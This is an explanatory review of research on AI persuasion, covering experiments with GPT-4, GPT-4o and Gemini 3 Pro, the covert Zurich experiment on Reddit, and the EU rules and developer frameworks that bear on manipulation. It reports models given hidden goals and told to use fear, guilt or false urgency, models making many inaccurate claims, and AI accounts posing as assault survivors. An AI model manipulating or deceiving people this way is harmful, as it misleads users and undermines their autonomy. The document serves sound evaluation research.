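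Hackenburg and colleagues also instructed the models to use different strategies. Instructions to use facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the person's moral values and asking at length about their views before arguing were both less effective than the simple instruction. Each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

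Rational persuasion is supposed to work by giving people facts, but many of the models' claims were wrong. An automated fact-checker rated 81% of all claims accurate, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professionals. When the newer GPT-4o was told to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, almost 30% of claims were inaccurate.

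When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive, so the false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. More likely, a model runs out of true claims when it makes a large number of them.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. A persuasion score therefore can't distinguish a model that informs people from one that misinforms them, so evaluators also have to check the claims. On Klenk's account, a model that has learned to produce persuasive claims whether or not they are true comes close to manipulation, even if it uses no emotional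 tricks.

The same study compared AI with people who persuade competitively or professionally. The AI models moved opinions 4.6 points more than 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and the models 294. When the researchers limited the models to human message length and speed, the models no longer had an advantage over debaters who had since received coaching. This again suggests that the AI's advantage came from the volume of information it provided.

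#### Does personal information help?

Many people fear that AI will persuade by tailoring its arguments to each person. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested this in ten-minute online debates with 900 participants. Each participant defended an assigned side of a question, such as whether students should wear uniforms, against GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents knew the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

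When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent would agree more with its side after the debate were 81.2% higher than in debates between two people without such information. When GPT-4 and a person were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was therefore more persuasive 64.4% of the time (1.812 ÷ 2.812). Without the information, GPT-4 had no statistically significant advantage over people.

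Readers took this as evidence that personalisation works, as the original article claimed, but that claim rested partly on a calculation error. In the *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), the difference between GPT-4 with and without personal information is no longer significant (P = 0.07, corrected from 0.04). The estimated benefit is still large, at 48.7% higher odds, but the interval runs from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher.

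The much larger 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation added 0.4 points on average and never more than one point. Current evidence therefore gives little support to the idea that giving a model a few facts about someone makes it much more persuasive. Neither study tested a system that could draw on a year of daily conversations with the same person, including information about their fears.

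#### Changing minds and getting people to act

The model that changes people's opinions most is not necessarily the best at getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had models ask people to sign real petitions with their name and email address. In the second of two experiments, the conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

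Across 15 combinations of model and type of conversation in the first experiment, the effect on people's support for a petition was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the effect on whether they signed it. The strategy based on facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst of eight at getting signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures came mainly from people who already did. A safety test that measures only beliefs could therefore miss a model that is good at getting sympathisers to act.

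### The Google DeepMind study

Akbulut and colleagues designed their study to measure process and outcome together. They ran nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people: 3,590 in the United Kingdom, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India. The experiments covered public policy, personal finance and health in each country.

In the policy experiments, people considered proposals such as letting the police use live facial recognition. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they chose between two invented food supplements, one stronger and one with fewer risks. They gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after learning more.

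The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three sources of information. A control group turned over cards with one-sided arguments. A second group talked to a model that had a hidden goal, such as promoting the risky fund, but was told not to deceive anyone. A third talked to a model that had a hidden goal and was told to use specific manipulative techniques. Each conversation had at least five turns.

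Participants then made decisions that seemed to involve real money. In the policy experiments, Americans could donate some or all of a $3 bonus to a campaign group. In the finance experiments, they could keep an extra dollar or invest it in the plan they had just made, with a chance of doubling it or losing half. In the health experiments, they could trade their bonus for a trial of the supplement. They could also take a step that cost nothing, such as signing a petition or asking to see an adviser.

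The study reports its results as odds ratios. Its published counts give these approximate percentages:

| | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance: switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health: switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
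| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The figures for switching sides include only people who had started out against the position that the cards or the model promoted.

Both versions of the model were better than the cards at switching people's views on policy and finance. On health, only the version told to manipulate was better. The effects on money were smaller, and only those in finance were statistically significant. Investing the bonus is also weak evidence of harm, because people invested in whichever plan they ended up with, and someone who has learned about funds may have good reason to feel confident.

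The comparison with cards makes some results hard to interpret. The cards were also one-sided, so the table compares two kinds of persuasion. The study had no group that received balanced information and no group that received no information. The health cards worked unusually well, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users. Participants also found the model repetitive and less helpful on health, and Akbulut and colleagues suspect that its built-in safeguards made its responses stiff. The weak results on health might therefore be due to effective cards, a cautious model or wary participants.

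In 22 of 24 comparisons, the answers or spending of people in India differed significantly from those of people in Britain or the United States, which is a good reason to test there. But the comparisons pooled all three sources of information, including the cards, so they don't show whether the model manipulated people in India more or less successfully.

#### Do manipulative techniques work?

An LLM judge checked the policy conversations for eight techniques: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, blaming an out-group, casting doubt on the user's perception, and casting doubt on the sources around them. The model used at least one of these in 30.3% of its replies when told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate.

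It therefore manipulated more than three times as often in the first case, but it did not change significantly more minds. On policy, 49% of people switched sides with one version and 46% with the other, and almost the same share donated with each. Across all three subjects, the two versions differed significantly in only three of 12 comparisons.

People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it blamed an out-group or cast doubt on other sources. These are correlations, so they can't show that appealing to guilt backfires. A model may start doing it because the person is already resisting.

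Akbulut and colleagues conclude that evaluators should measure how often a model manipulates separately from how often it succeeds. The evidence for this is good but limited, because the judge scored only the policy conversations. In the health conversations, 55% of people switched sides with the model told to manipulate and 41% with the other, but nobody counted the techniques that might explain the gap.

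### What can transcripts reveal?

A test based only on transcripts measures process harm. This is worth knowing if manipulation is wrong whether or not it works, and developers can measure it before anyone outside the company uses the model. But they can't use the rate of manipulative replies to estimate how many people a model will influence. If an update cut that rate from 30% to 9%, a developer might announce that the model had become much safer even though it still changed as many minds as before.

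Transcript tests can also measure the wrong things. DeepMind's eight techniques do not include simply stating a false fact. A model could therefore score well while giving users large numbers of confident, partly false statistics, a style of argument that experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest is among the most persuasive.

Even the count of manipulative techniques is uncertain. DeepMind's judge was 95% accurate on clear examples labelled by experts, but it matched human labels only 57% of the time on harder cases. Nobody has a precise rule for when a warning about a real danger becomes an appeal to fear.

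Replacing the person with a simulated user also changes the count. In simulated policy conversations, the share of replies with a manipulative technique rose to 64.5% for the model told to manipulate and 22.3% for the one with only a hidden goal, more than twice the rates with real people. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) also simulates the outcome by having models try to change the opinion of a voter played by OpenAI's o4-mini. Nearly all the models succeed more than half the time, but because the voter is itself a model, this does not measure how easily people change their opinions.

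Asking people how persuasive a message seems is not a reliable way to measure its effect either. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) cites research on political messages in which such ratings rarely matched the messages' real effects.

### Do laboratory effects overstate real influence?

Participants in all these experiments were paid for their attention, which political campaigns spend most of their effort getting. Chen and colleagues divide persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it, and object that most research on AI persuasion measures only acceptance. If a chatbot shifts the opinions of people who talk to it by an average of 10 points, but only one voter in 100 will talk to it, average opinion among all voters moves by 0.1 points.

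Counting both steps, they estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and about $100 with ordinary campaign methods, but campaigns could expand the ordinary methods much more easily. Their chatbots, based on Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, were about as persuasive as campaign videos.

Other sceptics argue from experience. Simon and Altay, in *Generative AI and elections*, call current concerns overblown. A longer version of their case, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet*, notes that the large effects many people predicted for the 2024 elections did not happen, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will keep following little political news, whatever AI can do.

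One part of this case is weaker for newer models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment from August 2025 with 12,988 people, in which all four models changed opinions on immigration more than the experiment's human condition did. The argument about attention still holds for a campaign that has to find an audience, but it is weaker for a company whose chatbot people already consult every day, since that company could influence its users without paying to reach them. The 2024 elections offer little evidence about this possibility.

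#### Effects that fade

The effects also shrink with time. In September 2026, the researchers who had compared AI with elite debaters contacted their participants again, five to ten months after the conversations. The effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Four and a half months after their conversations about a charity, people who had talked to AI were no more generous than those who had talked to a professional fundraiser.

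An effect of 1.9 points after one conversation of about 14 minutes is still notable, and a small effect may be enough for someone who only needs to influence a vote next week. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect. This is probably the largest gap in the evidence, because most people who use chatbots have many conversations.

#### Small stakes and false stories

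The stakes in these studies are deliberately low. A person who gives away a $3 bonus loses little and may guard their savings more carefully, but researchers can't ethically test this by manipulating people into serious losses. Akbulut and colleagues therefore treat small changes as a sign of possible larger ones, and add that small harms to individuals can add up to a large harm across a society.

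Realistic experiments also tend to require deception. DeepMind's study used campaign groups, funds and supplements that did not exist. To keep participants from discovering this, the researchers stopped them from leaving the browser window, which also stopped them from checking the model's claims as they could at home. Afterwards, participants watched a video, read an explanation and had to pass a quiz on it.

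Such debriefing protects people but makes lasting effects harder to measure. Participants in the 2025 political study were also debriefed before they left, so the 36% to 42% that remained after a month had persisted despite both the passage of time and the researchers' explanation, which a real manipulator would not provide.

Experiments that measure persuasion can also produce data for making AI more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues trained their reply-scoring model on more than 56,000 conversations from their own experiments. The UK AI Security Institute does not allow the researchers to share most of the transcripts from the later study with debaters, partly because others could use them to train more persuasive models.

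### The Reddit experiment

In a covert field experiment, people encounter the AI in ordinary life instead of being paid to attend to it. Researchers at the University of Zurich ran one on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Over about four months, their AI accounts posted 1,783 comments without disclosing that they were written by AI. Posters award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view, and the accounts received 137, according to The Decoder.

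That is about one delta for every 13 comments. Human commenters earn deltas too, so this figure alone can't show whether AI was more persuasive than people. The deltas also came from people who had asked others to change their minds. A delta records what someone declared in public, not whether they still believed it a week later.

404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the accounts argued while posing as a survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Readers who gave weight to that experience were deceived, because it was invented. The experiment therefore caused process harm, even to readers who were not persuaded, under any of the philosophers' definitions of manipulation that include deception.

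The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and called it unauthorised. The university stood by its approval of the study but gave the lead researcher a warning (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). Reddit's chief lawyer called the project "improper and highly unethical", and the university said the results would not be published (404 Media, *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*).

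Researchers could get some of the same realism with consent. They might recruit people who agree to let an AI account try to change their mind about something online, sometime in the next three months. Participants would be more suspicious than usual at first, but probably less so after several uneventful weeks.

### What do rules and safety frameworks ask for?

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative uses of AI. Akbulut and colleagues explain that Article 5 covers systems that use subliminal techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only if they cause or are likely to cause "significant harm". The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcome.

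To apply Article 5, a regulator needs evidence of the technique, of a change in people's behaviour, and of actual or likely significant harm. Transcripts can provide evidence of the technique, and a randomised experiment can show that behaviour changed. Neither is likely to establish significant harm, so regulators would also need complaints, company records and studies of people who have already used the system.

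Developers have to decide before release, when there are no real victims to study, so Akbulut and colleagues also count process harm, although the EU's definitions give it less weight. Google published earlier results from their experiments in the Gemini 3 Pro model card and in a report under the Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on severe risks. The later paper added the counts of manipulative techniques.

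Other developers have used weaker evidence. OpenAI rated its o1 model a "medium" risk for persuasion, but Chen and colleagues object that OpenAI relied mainly on how persuasive raters found the model's messages. They consider Anthropic's method sounder in this respect because Anthropic asked people for their opinion before and after they read an argument. However, Anthropic tested single written arguments, and conversation was considerably more persuasive in later experiments.
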